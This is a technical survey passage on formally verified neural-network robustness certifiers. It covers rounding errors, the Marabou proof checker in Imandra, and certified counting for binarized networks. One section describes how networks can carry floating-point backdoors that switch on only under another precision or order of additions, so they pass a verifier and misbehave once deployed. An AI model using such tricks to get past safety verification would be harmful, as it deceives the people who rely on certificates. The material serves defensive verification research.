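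The two certifiers therefore leave the user exposed to different errors:

| | Dafny certifier | Murray's certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Network in the theorem | computes with real numbers | rounds every operation |
| What has a machine-checked proof | the program | the method |
| Possible source of false certificates | rounding in the network | a mistake in the Python code |
| Time to compute the CIFAR-10 constants | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |
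| CIFAR-10 outputs certified | 46.12% | 18.90%, or 32.95% with measurements |

The more likely error depends on where the network comes from. A developer who trained the network in the usual way can expect small rounding errors, and no attack on such networks showed the Dafny certifier's answers to be wrong at the standard ε. For someone who downloads a network from a stranger, the biases are the greater risk, and the Dafny certifier does not detect them.

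Another option is to run both programs and require an output to pass both checks. This would lose almost no certificates, because any output that passes the stricter check should also pass the Dafny certifier's, apart from tiny differences in the constants. The Dafny certifier would catch a mistake that made the real-arithmetic part of the Python too lenient, but not one in the rounding allowance. A better solution, which Murray names as future work, is to generate the running program from the Rocq development (*extraction*).

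The Rocq proof also relies on ten axioms about the operator norm, one for its existence and nine for its standard properties, and on six axioms from Rocq's standard library. It covers only activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh.

### Networks that detect where they run

Rounding depends on both the precision and the order of operations, so a network can behave differently on two computers that both follow the IEEE standard. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity exploited this to build networks with a backdoor that activates only in certain environments, such as a machine that uses another precision or adds numbers in another order. The verifier analyses the network in one environment and reports that it is safe, but the network misbehaves in the other.

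The calculation 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ distinguishes double precision from single precision. In double precision, the result is 1. Single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. A network can use this result as a switch.

Detecting the order works in a similar way. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides, gives the example of adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, where the representable numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart:

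| Order | Result | Interval that a verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

In the first order, each 1 is too small to change the sum. In the second, the two ones are added first, and their total of 2 is large enough to change it. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0 in the first order and 2 in the second, so the network has a switch that depends on the order of addition.

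The last column shows why careful rounding in the verifier does not prevent this. If a verifier that uses rounded interval arithmetic adds the two ones first, no rounding occurs and its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. That interval is correct for real arithmetic, but a deployed network that adds in the other order gets 2⁵³, which lies outside it.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish *theoretical soundness* from *practical soundness*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network outputs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic and related methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of guarantees the safety of deployed networks.

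Someone who controls the deployment could submit a network for certification on one kind of machine and later activate the backdoor by moving the network to another kind, without changing any weights.

### Verifiers that allow for the order of additions

A verifier can either fix the order of additions, and apply only to programs that use that order, or compute bounds that hold for every order.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) take the first approach. They translate a network into a C program and pass it to program verifiers that model floating point. The C code specifies the order of additions, so the result applies to that code and not to the same network on a graphics processor. The approach is also limited to small networks. According to Murray, their largest benchmark network has 170,000 parameters, fewer than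 the smallest network he used, and the verifiers solve few of the problems.

Murray's own method belongs mostly to the second group. The limit γₙ is valid for any order of additions because it assumes the largest possible rounding error at every step. A network containing a number like 2⁵³ would get an enormous rounding allowance, and the certifier would refuse to certify its outputs. However, his Rocq proof covers only adding the list in order from one end to the other, and the extension to other orders rests on a standard textbook result. Each certificate also applies only to one stated precision, so a single-precision certificate does not cover later runs of the network in half precision.

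In February 2026, Szász announced two new verifiers aimed at this problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. They use an algorithm designed to account for how floating-point sums vary with the order of addition. Szász claims in the slides that this approach is "uniquely capable" of bounding the effect of the backdoors, but the slides contain no results, and the work was still in preparation for publication.

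The claim of uniqueness is questionable because GPUPoly's developers had already said that its answers hold for any order of additions. Murray accepted their statement without checking it. His explanation of why GPUPoly's treatment of additions is sound applies only to the order GPUPoly uses, and the table above shows that an interval computed in one order may not contain the result of adding in another.

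### Hardware effects outside the proofs

Even a proof that covers every order of additions assumes that each operation rounds as the IEEE standard prescribes, but much of the hardware and software for neural networks does not fully follow that standard.

One departure is that some programs replace any result below the normal range of the format with 0, which is faster. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, does this in single and double precision and offers no supported way to switch it off, so he ran his networks with other software. He also worked out how to enlarge the rounding allowance to cover this behaviour, but he has not proved this extension in Rocq. In single precision, the allowance grows by about 10⁻³⁸ per operation.

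Graphics processors are harder to model. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS contain many routines for multiplying matrices and choose among them based on the processor and matrix size. These routines split up the sums differently. A single device typically repeats its results exactly, but two types of processor may use different routines and get different results.

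Nvidia's tensor cores, its fastest circuits for multiplying matrices, also depart from the standard in how they round. They cut off digits when aligning numbers for addition, and the number of digits they keep varies between chip generations. Nvidia does not officially document this. Murray leaves such hardware-specific routines to future work, along with *fused* operations, which combine several calculations into one. He also has not yet modeled processors that multiply in half precision and add in single precision, although doing so could make certificates possible for formats in which his current method accepts nothing.

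Other researchers are working out how the hardware does arithmetic. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues devised tests that reveal how tensor cores round, handle very small numbers and order their additions. They used the results to reproduce matrix products from three generations of Nvidia processors exactly on a CPU, in all their test cases. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a similar project, MMA-Sim, which models the matrix instructions of ten Nvidia and AMD processor architectures bit for bit. *TAO* (2025) describes FPRev, which finds the order in which a given combination of software and hardware adds numbers.

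These models can replay a calculation on a particular input, but a robustness certificate needs an error bound that holds for every input within ε of it. The models could still provide the precise description of hardware rounding that the proofs currently lack. Someone would then have to prove error bounds for that description, and the proof would depend on tests having correctly identified how an undocumented chip behaves.

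## A verified proof checker for the Marabou verifier

The Dafny certifier's developers proved its calculations correct, but the network verifier Marabou is much larger. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe Marabou as a complex library for several platforms and consider a direct proof of its code "close to infeasible". Instead, they verified only a proof checker for the certificates that Marabou can output when it answers "holds".

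### How Marabou searches

To verify a property, Marabou looks for a counterexample. It describes the network with two variables per neuron, b for the number that enters the ReLU and f for the number that leaves it. The weights become linear equations between these variables. The permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs become lower and upper bounds, and each neuron adds the constraint f = ReLU(b). If no assignment of numbers satisfies all the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints together, they are *unsatisfiable*, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

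Simplex, a standard algorithm, can solve linear equations with bounds, but ReLU is not linear, although it has two linear *phases*. In the inactive phase, b is at most 0 and f is 0. In the active phase, b is at least 0 and f equals b. Marabou first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves the rest. If the rest has no solution, neither does the whole problem. If there is a solution and it satisfies every ReLU constraint, it is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one case for each phase, and repeats the process on both. The cases form a search tree, and the property holds if the linear constraints at every leaf have no solution.

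Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons. In slightly simplified form, the input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, the input x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the equations are

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁, y = f₂.

Marabou must determine whether the output y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. It cannot, because x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, which makes b₂ at most −2 and y equal to 0. But Marabou has to split into cases to show this, because the linear constraints alone allow x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, b₁ = 1, f₁ = 0, b₂ = 0 and f₂ = y = 0.25, which violates both ReLU constraints.

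### One vector that shows a contradiction

Simplex may take thousands of steps to find that a leaf has no solution. The *Farkas lemma*, a classical result about linear constraints, lets a checker confirm this without repeating those steps.

Suppose that x₁ − x₂ = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 3 and 4. These constraints contradict each other, because x₁ − x₂ is at most 2 − 3 = −1.

With several equations, the contradiction may appear only after multiplying each equation by some number and adding them up. Write the equations as Ax = 0 and the bounds as l ≤ x ≤ u, and let w be a vector with one multiplier for each equation. The sum is a single equation

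c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0, where c = wᵀA.

The left-hand side is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If this largest value is negative, the constraints have no solution. Conversely, by the Farkas lemma, whenever the constraints have no solution, some w makes this largest value negative. The example has one equation, so w is a single number, which is 1.

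The checker needs only the first direction. The converse is relevant to Marabou because it guarantees that there is a vector to output. Isac and colleagues obtain the vector from Simplex. Every equation that Simplex derives is a sum of multiples of the original equations, so Marabou only has to record the multipliers. Checking the vector takes multiplications, additions and one comparison, but no division.

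### A certificate for the whole tree

The certificate is a copy of the search tree with a proof of contradiction at every leaf. For the two-neuron network it has three leaves:

| Leaf | What the splits add | Combined equation | Largest value of its left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | b₁ ≤ 0, f₁ = 0 | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0 | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First active, second inactive | f₁ = b₁, f₂ = 0 | none needed | f₂ = 0 contradicts f₂ ≥ 0.25 |
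| Both active | f₁ = b₁, f₂ = b₂, b₂ ≥ 0 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0 | −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

The checker starts at the root and visits every node. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, since otherwise a faulty certificate could leave out a case. At each leaf, it computes the combined equation and its largest value.

Marabou computes its vectors in floating point, but small errors in them usually do no harm. At the last leaf, the multiplier for f₁ = b₁ is −2. If rounding had made it −1.99, the combined equation would also contain the terms 0.01b₁ and −0.01f₁. Since b₁ is at most 4 and f₁ is at least 0, the largest value would be −1.96, which is still negative.

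Splitting on every ReLU would take far too long, so Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables as it searches. Some of the new bounds follow from the linear equations. For these, Marabou keeps two vectors per variable, which record how the variable's current lower and upper bounds follow from the bounds at that node. It updates these vectors with each improvement, so the record doesn't grow with the number of improvements, which may reach many thousands.

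Other bounds follow from a ReLU, and no sum of equations can justify them. For example, if f is at most 5, then b is at most 5. Marabou stores each such bound as a *bound lemma*, which consists of the new bound, the rule that produced it, and a Farkas vector for the bound to which Marabou applied the rule. The checker permits only a fixed list of rules.

Bound lemmas can make splits unnecessary, and in the two-neuron network, two of them replace both splits. The first equation gives b₁ ≥ 1. One rule turns a positive lower bound on b into a lower bound on f, so f₁ ≥ 1, and the second equation then gives b₂ ≤ −2. Another rule sets f to 0 when b cannot be positive, so f₂ = 0, which contradicts f₂ ≥ 0.25.

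For a hard problem, the tree and its certificate can be exponentially large in the number of ReLUs. Isac and colleagues point out that if a method always produced short certificates, NP would equal coNP, which is an open conjecture that may well be false.

### The checker in C++

Isac and colleagues knew of no earlier network verifier that could prove its "holds" answers. They tested Marabou on four properties for each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, which are designed to avoid collisions between aircraft. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of the 180 combinations. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the search.

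If the vector at a leaf fails the check, Marabou's answer may be wrong, or only the vector may be flawed. To find out which, the checker can pass the leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. Such solvers are far too slow to verify whole networks, but the problems at the leaves are much simpler.

Isac and colleagues wrote the checker in C++ and proposed that users simply trust it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes it as a part of Marabou that computes in floating point, and argues that certificates are only as reliable as the program that checks them. Rounding could in principle make this checker accept a vector that proves nothing. Suppose the largest value at a leaf is 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.5. This equals 0.5, which is not negative, so there is no contradiction. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so the checker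 computes −0.5 and accepts the leaf.

### Rewriting the checker for proof

Imandra is an industrial proof assistant whose programming language is a subset of the functional language OCaml. Developers can write a program in it, prove theorems about that program and run it, without making a separate mathematical model that might differ from the code. Its real numbers are exact and can be any length, so calculations with them have no rounding errors.

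In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) moved the checker to Imandra but proved only basic facts of linear algebra about it, such as that multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its dot products by the same number. They tried two ways of storing vectors. Plain lists are easy to reason about, but to reach the hundredth entry a program has to step through the 99 before it. Sparse vectors, built on search trees, give faster access, but there are few existing theorems about them. Later proofs have used lists.

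On five ACAS Xu certificates, a full check took the list version between 5 and 37 minutes and the C++ checker between 3 and 15 seconds, so the list version was about 120 to 180 times slower. The verified checker could also accept the bound lemmas without checking them, which cut the list version's time by about four-fifths. The sparse-vector version was faster than the list version in this mode but slower in a full check, which took up to 3.4 hours.

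The proof also required a different form of the Farkas lemma. Existing proofs of the matrix version in Rocq depend on large matrix libraries, so Desmartin and colleagues restated the lemma for lists of linear expressions. Each equation becomes an expression that must equal 0. Each upper bound becomes uᵢ − xᵢ ≥ 0 and each lower bound becomes xᵢ − lᵢ ≥ 0. A contradiction is now a sum of multiples of these expressions, with no negative multipliers for the bounds, in which all the variables cancel and a negative number remains. For the example with x₁ and x₂, the sum is

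(x₁ − x₂) + (2 − x₁) + (x₂ − 3) = −1.

If x₁ and x₂ satisfied all the constraints, the first bracket would be 0 and the other two would be at least 0, so the total could not be −1. The general proof likewise shows that the sum is negative and that a solution would make it at least 0. The machine-checked proof in Imandra takes nearly 200 lines, including its supporting lemmas. The Dafny certifier, by contrast, assumes its main facts of linear algebra as axioms.

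Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) proved this lemma and connected it to Marabou's constraints in the preprint *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. They also proved that the two phases of a ReLU cover every case and that each of Marabou's eight rules for bound lemmas is valid. They proved these results separately and left a theorem about the whole checker for later.

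Another change simplified that theorem. In the 2022 design, the active phase of a split added the equation f = b to the problem. The 2025 version gives each ReLU an extra variable a, with a = f − b, from the start. The active phase then sets the bounds of a to 0, so splits change only bounds and every node has the same equations.

### What the theorem covers

The 2025 checker is a short recursive function. In simplified form:

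```
check(equations, bounds, relus, tree)
{
  if tree is a leaf with vector w {
    return (largest value of the combined equation for w) < 0;
  }
  // tree is a split with two branches
  return the split is valid for relus
     and check(equations, bounds for left branch, relus, left branch)
     and check(equations, bounds for right branch, relus, right branch);
}
```

A split separates either the two phases of a ReLU or the values of one variable, with x ≤ k in one branch and x ≥ k in the other. Desmartin and colleagues proved that if this function returns true, no assignment of real numbers satisfies the equations, the bounds and the ReLU constraints together.

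The proof is by induction over the tree. At a leaf, the Farkas lemma rules out any solution. At a split, every solution of the problem being split is also a solution of at least one of the two branches. A solution at the root would therefore also be a solution at some leaf, which is impossible.

The step for a ReLU split has to examine every entry in the lists of bounds, because changing one entry must leave the others unchanged. Connecting the linear expressions to Marabou's original constraints also took some work. Imandra proved the part about equations with little guidance, but the proof about bounds had to reconcile code that looks up the i-th entry of a list with code that goes through the list from the front.

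Like the theorem about the Dafny certifier, this one covers only soundness. It also leaves out bound lemmas, which Desmartin and colleagues describe as key to verifying larger networks. The function printed in the paper takes these lemmas from the certificate but ignores them, so it should reject any certificate that depends on them. The researchers have implemented the checks for bound lemmas in Imandra, but name proving those checks sound as the next step, although the 2024 preprint had already proved each rule separately.

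### Results on two benchmarks

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of problems that Marabou can solve quickly. One involves a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other involves a network that steers a robot. They ran Marabou with bound lemmas switched off and excluded certificates of 5 megabytes or more.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
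|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve a problem | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average check in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average check in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The paper reports that the Imandra checker takes 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou takes to solve the problem. Compared with the C++ checker, it is about 900 times slower on the robot problems and about 8,000 times slower on the vehicle problems. A user who waited 5.4 seconds for an answer now waits about 30 seconds for a checked one. That is acceptable for a certification file, which somebody prepares once, but these networks are small, and the averages leave out the largest certificates.

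Desmartin and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to exact arithmetic and the use of lists. Lists are especially wasteful here because most vector entries are 0.

The agreement suggests that rounding did not affect the C++ checker's results on these problems, but it is weaker evidence about harder ones. In 2023, the developers planned to look for certificates on which the C++ checker fails because of rounding and the exact checker succeeds, but the 2025 paper reports none. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) mention at least one candidate in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, an ACAS Xu problem that either failed the C++ check or ran out of memory. They suspect that Marabou's arithmetic is unstable on it. The 2025 test of the Imandra checker did not include ACAS Xu.

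### What users still have to trust

The theorem starts from a list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. Marabou produces this list from the network and the property, and nobody has proved that it does so correctly. If Marabou misread a weight or a layer, it could produce a valid certificate for a different network. Similarly, a mistake in the property, such as a bound on the wrong output, could lead to a valid certificate for the wrong property. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to the original question about the network, and from there to Vehicle, a language for writing such properties more readably.

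Marabou also simplifies each problem before the search begins, and the certificates do not cover this step. In the 2025 test, simplification alone solved some of the problems, and Marabou produced no certificates for these. For the others, an error in the simplification would put wrong constraints at the root of the tree, and the checker would accept them without proof.

The program that reads the certificate from a file is also unproved. If it misreads a vector, the checker would probably just reject the certificate, because the theorem holds for any vector. Misreading an equation or bound is more dangerous because it changes the problem being checked.

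Users also have to trust Imandra to accept only valid proofs and to run the checker as its logic defines it. In the 2023 version, the checker was translated into OCaml with imandra-extract and compiled for speed. Anyone who runs it this way relies on that tool, the OCaml compiler and Zarith, the library that does the exact arithmetic. A bug in Zarith's addition could undo the advantage of exact arithmetic over floating point.

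Finally, the theorem is about networks that compute with real numbers, so it protects users from rounding in the verifier but not in the deployed network. Suppose Marabou's solver loses a small term when adding it to a huge one, as MIPVerify's solvers did in the attack by Zombori and colleagues, and therefore misses a counterexample. The constraints still have a solution, so no valid certificate exists, and the checker would reject any certificate Marabou produced. However, networks with the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, which depend on precision or on the order of additions, could receive valid certificates.

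Certificate production also works with only some of Marabou's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes the verifier's current design. It covers functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, but not curved ones. The false answers that SoundnessBench found in the 2023 version were for tanh networks and vision transformers, which contain curved functions, so this checker could not have caught them.

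### Smaller certificates

Certificates grow large because Marabou stores every bound lemma it derives, before it can tell whether the proof will need it. In Isac and colleagues' tests for their 2025 paper on minimization, the average ACAS Xu certificate contained 302,021 vectors. Certificates this large slow down the checker and can exhaust memory during the search.

Their method removes unnecessary lemmas in two stages. First, it traces each contradiction back to its origins. The combined equation at a leaf uses the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of those with negative coefficients. If one of these bounds came from a bound lemma, the method keeps that lemma and traces its vector in the same way. Once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where a lemma applies, it can delete the lemma if no trace has reached it.

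The largest value at a leaf is often well below 0, so the second stage can remove some lemmas and still keep that value negative. Suppose that, in the example with x₁ and x₂, the upper bound on x₁ was 2.5 and a bound lemma lowered it to 2. With the lemma, the largest value of x₁ − x₂ is −1. Without it, the value is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The method removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops when the next removal would use up the remaining margin. A variant starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, because removing one of these may make others unnecessary.

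As printed, the algorithm also removes a lemma when doing so brings the largest value to exactly 0, which is no longer a contradiction. If the program does the same, the checker will reject the certificate. The user could then lose a valid answer but would not get a false one, so the minimizer, like Marabou, does not have to be part of the trusted base.

Across six benchmarks, the variant reduced the average number of vectors by 37% to 82% and the checking time by about 30% to 88%. It added at most 20% to Marabou's running time. On ACAS Xu, the average certificate shrank to 53,145 vectors, the average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, and the average search time rose from 266 seconds to 288. Tracing back alone achieved most of the reduction, at 80%. Marabou also solved more ACAS Xu problems within the memory limit.

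These times are all for the C++ checker. Minimization would not have shortened the certificates in the 2025 test of the Imandra checker, because it removes only bound lemmas and that test ran without them. Minimization could help a great deal once the theorem covers bound lemmas, since checking them took about four-fifths of the time in the 2023 list version.

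## Certified answers for binarized networks

Marabou's checker does not protect users from rounding in the deployed network. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, avoid most of this problem by using only *binarized neural networks*, in which every neuron outputs a single bit, so a logical formula can describe the network exactly. They built a solver that decides whether such a network is robust around an input and a counter that estimates how many nearby inputs break robustness. Checkers with machine-checked correctness proofs then confirm the answers of both.

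### A neuron as a constraint

Each neuron takes inputs that are 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight of 1 or −1, and adds a whole number, the bias. It outputs 1 if the total is at least 0, and otherwise 0. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and bias −1 outputs 1 exactly when

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0.

Write ¬x₂ for the opposite of x₂, which is 1 − x₂, and x₄ for the neuron's output. The neuron then becomes the constraint

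x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 ↔ x₄,

where ↔ means that the two sides are both true or both false. On the input (1, 0, 0), two of the three terms are 1, so the neuron outputs 1. On (1, 1, 0), only one term is 1, so it outputs 0. The formula for a whole network has one such constraint for each neuron.

Training usually leaves real numbers in the network as well, because a step called batch normalization rescales each neuron's total. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, show how to remove them. In their example, where the inputs are −1 or 1, a neuron outputs 1 when

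(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) · 0.8 + 2 ≥ 0.

Rearranging this shows that at least 1.065 of the three inputs must be 1. The number of such inputs is a whole number, so rounding 1.065 up to 2 gives an equivalent condition.

After this step, a neuron only counts bits. Computers add small whole numbers exactly, regardless of order, so backdoors that depend on precision or on the order of additions cannot work. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, recommend binarized networks partly for this reason.

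Rounding can still matter at the network's input and output. The last layer of Jia and Rinard's networks outputs real-valued scores. In the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, a program first shrinks each image to 10 × 10 pixels and makes every pixel black or white, and a rounding error there could flip a pixel close to the cut-off. The deployed program should also use the whole-number thresholds, because evaluating the batch-normalization formula in floating point could produce a different bit when the formula's real-valued threshold is extremely close to a whole number.

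### Whether and how many

For these networks, the distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ. The solver tests robustness at a perturbation bound ε by combining the network's constraints with two conditions: at most ε input bits have changed, and the output is different. The output is robust if the combined formula has no solution, and any solution is a counterexample.

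Baluta and colleagues argue that the existence of a counterexample often means little, since training is a statistical process and some errors are to be expected. In their robustness benchmark, 835 of the 960 queries have at least one counterexample, so counting counterexamples is more informative than checking whether one exists. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, they estimated that an average of 561 of the 5,051 inputs within two flipped pixels of the original, or about 11%, changed the prediction.

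Random sampling would also give an estimate, but when counterexamples are rare it needs far too many samples to give a useful guarantee.

### What an approximate count guarantees

The counter uses the ApproxMC algorithm, which adds random *parity constraints* to the formula. Each constraint selects a random set of input bits, and a coin flip determines whether the number of 1s among them must be odd or even. Each solution satisfies a given constraint with probability one half, so each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions.

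The algorithm adds constraints until fewer than 73 solutions remain, counts those, and doubles the result once for each constraint. If 46 solutions remain after two constraints, the estimate is 46 × 4 = 184. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the program outputs 184 for a formula with 180 solutions. If the original formula has fewer than 73 solutions, the count is exact.

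A single round can be far off, since a random constraint may remove many more or many fewer than half of the solutions. Tan and colleagues proved that a round is too far off with probability at most 0.36. The algorithm therefore runs nine rounds and outputs the median, which can be too far off only if at least five rounds are. If each round fails with probability 0.36, at least five fail about 19% of the time.

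With S for the true number of solutions and c for the output, the default guarantee is that

S/1.8 ≤ c ≤ 1.8 · S

with probability at least 80%. An output of 1,000 therefore means that the true number is probably between 556 and 1,800. This is too imprecise to show that a network with 561 counterexamples is more robust than one with 615. Users can ask for a smaller error, but when Baluta and colleagues reduced the permitted error from 80% to 10%, one set of queries took about 16 times as long. The counts hardly changed, which suggests that the actual errors are often much smaller than the guarantee allows.

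The 80% refers to the random bits that the algorithm draws, so a proof has to assume something about their source. Tan and colleagues call their result verification "modulo randomness" because they trust an external generator to supply independent, unbiased bits. This assumption can fail in practice, and during the project they found that the existing ApproxMC program sampled its bits with a slight bias.

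The theorem also applies only if the formula is fixed before the random bits are drawn. Someone who knew the bits in advance might be able to design a network whose count comes out too low. A user who repeats the count until the result looks good also loses the guarantee.

The 20% limit applies to all runs, including those that end without an answer. Suppose a faulty counter produced a valid certificate only when its count was wrong. The theorem ensures that at most 20% of its runs would yield a certified count, but all of those counts would be wrong. The theorem gives the stronger guarantee of a correct count in at least 80% of runs only if the counter produces a valid certificate for every possible choice of random bits.

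### From the solver to the checker

Earlier tools translated each neuron into *clauses*, statements that at least one of several conditions is true, so that an ordinary SAT solver could handle them. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents one such encoding, which can need millions of clauses for a few hundred neurons.

Yang and colleagues' solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, instead keeps each neuron as a single constraint. For each constraint, it tracks how many terms are true and how many are undecided. The output must be 1 if enough terms are true, and 0 if the true and undecided terms together are too few. Jia and Rinard had introduced this technique in their solver MiniSatCS, but MiniSatCS doesn't output proofs.

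When CryptoMiniSat-BNN finds that a formula has no solution, it writes a proof certificate, a list of steps that ends in a contradiction. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the neuron above and four more conditions: x₄ is false, "x₁ or ¬x₂" is true, "¬x₁ or x₃" is true, and an odd number of x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are true. The proof goes as follows:

1. Since x₄ is false, at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ is true. So x₁ and x₃ are not both true, and neither are ¬x₂ and x₃.
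2. If x₃ were true, x₁ would be false and x₂ true, which violates "x₁ or ¬x₂". So x₃ is false.
3. Then x₁ is false because of "¬x₁ or x₃", and x₂ is false because of "x₁ or ¬x₂".
4. This makes ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ true and x₁ false. Two is an even number, which contradicts the last condition.

The checker confirms a step about a neuron by assuming the opposite and counting the neuron's true terms. For example, if x₁ and x₃ were both true, the neuron would have two true terms, so x₄ would have to be true, but x₄ is false.

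To certify a count, the counter records how many parity constraints it used in each round. It also lists at least 73 solutions that exist without the last constraint and all the solutions that remain with it. The checker tests each listed solution, then obtains a proof from CryptoMiniSat-BNN that no others remain. Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so the checker does not have to repeat the counter's search for the right number of constraints. At the default settings, the checker needs at most nine such proofs per count, regardless of the network's size.

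Running benchmarks through the certificate checker during development exposed a bug in the solver. When a neuron's output was known to be 0, the solver rewrote the constraint with every term reversed but did not update its record of which terms to count as true, so it drew false conclusions about other neurons. Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing.

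### Proofs that reach machine code

Only two of the programs have machine-checked proofs:

| Program | Task | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | decides whether a formula has a solution | none |
| ApproxMCCert-BNN | estimates the number of solutions | none |
| FRAT-xor-bnn | adds hints to certificates to speed up checking | none |
| cake_xlrup-BNN | checks proofs that no solution exists | in HOL4, down to machine code |
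| CertCheck-BNN | checks counts | in Isabelle/HOL, for the checking algorithm |

The checker cake_xlrup-BNN is written in CakeML, a programming language in the ML family. Its developers proved in the proof assistant HOL4 that the source program accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. The CakeML compiler has its own HOL4 proof that the machine code it outputs behaves as the source program does. Together, the two proofs give a theorem about the checker's machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. The theorem still depends on a mathematical model of the processor and on assumptions about how the operating system reads and writes files.

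To prove the guarantee about counts, Yang and colleagues only had to define neuron constraints in Isabelle/HOL and apply an existing theorem. Tan and colleagues had already proved the ApproxMC guarantee there for any type of formula that can include parity constraints. Isabelle then generates a program in Standard ML, another language in the ML family. Hand-written code reads the files, supplies the random bits and calls cake_xlrup-BNN. Neither this code nor the step from Isabelle to machine code has been proved correct.

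The Isabelle theorem also assumes that the program checking for further solutions is correct. The HOL4 proof supports this assumption, but no machine-checked proof connects the two systems.

### Results

Yang and colleagues tested the tools on the 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues. The networks classify handwritten digits and have one to three hidden layers, with 70 to 400 hidden neurons in total. For the first question, they used only the 125 queries without a counterexample, since a counterexample needs no certificate. Each program had up to 500 seconds for these queries and 5,000 seconds for counts.

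| Question | Tools | Answered | Fully certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output robust? | CaDiCaL with cake_lpr (clauses) | 77 of 125 | 77 (62%) |
| | RoundingSat with VeriPB (linear inequalities) | 123 of 125 | 67 (54%) |
| | CryptoMiniSat-BNN with cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 of 125 | 124 (99%) |
| How many counterexamples? | ApproxMCCert with CertCheck (clauses) | 663 of 960 | 41 (4%) |
| | ApproxMCCert-BNN with CertCheck-BNN | 832 of 960 | 827 (86%) |

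The new tools were on average 9 times as fast as CaDiCaL with its checker and 218 times as fast as the earlier certified counter. Each average includes only queries that both the new and earlier tools certified. The 218 figure therefore comes from at most 41 queries and excludes the hundreds that the earlier tools could not finish.

The earlier counter usually found an answer but could not get it certified. Translating neurons into clauses adds a very large number of variables, and the counter's certificates must list the value of every variable in every solution. The added variables can also inflate the count. Baluta and colleagues show that the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 has one solution but its translation has two, because one added variable can take either value. A counter must ignore such variables to count correctly, whereas neuron constraints do not need them.

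Checking takes somewhat longer than solving. The published averages count each failure as twice the time limit. Removing these penalties gives averages of about 16 seconds to solve a robustness query and 44 seconds to solve and check it. A count took about two minutes, or almost six with the check. In the earlier tests by Tan and colleagues, which used formulas from many other fields, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting.

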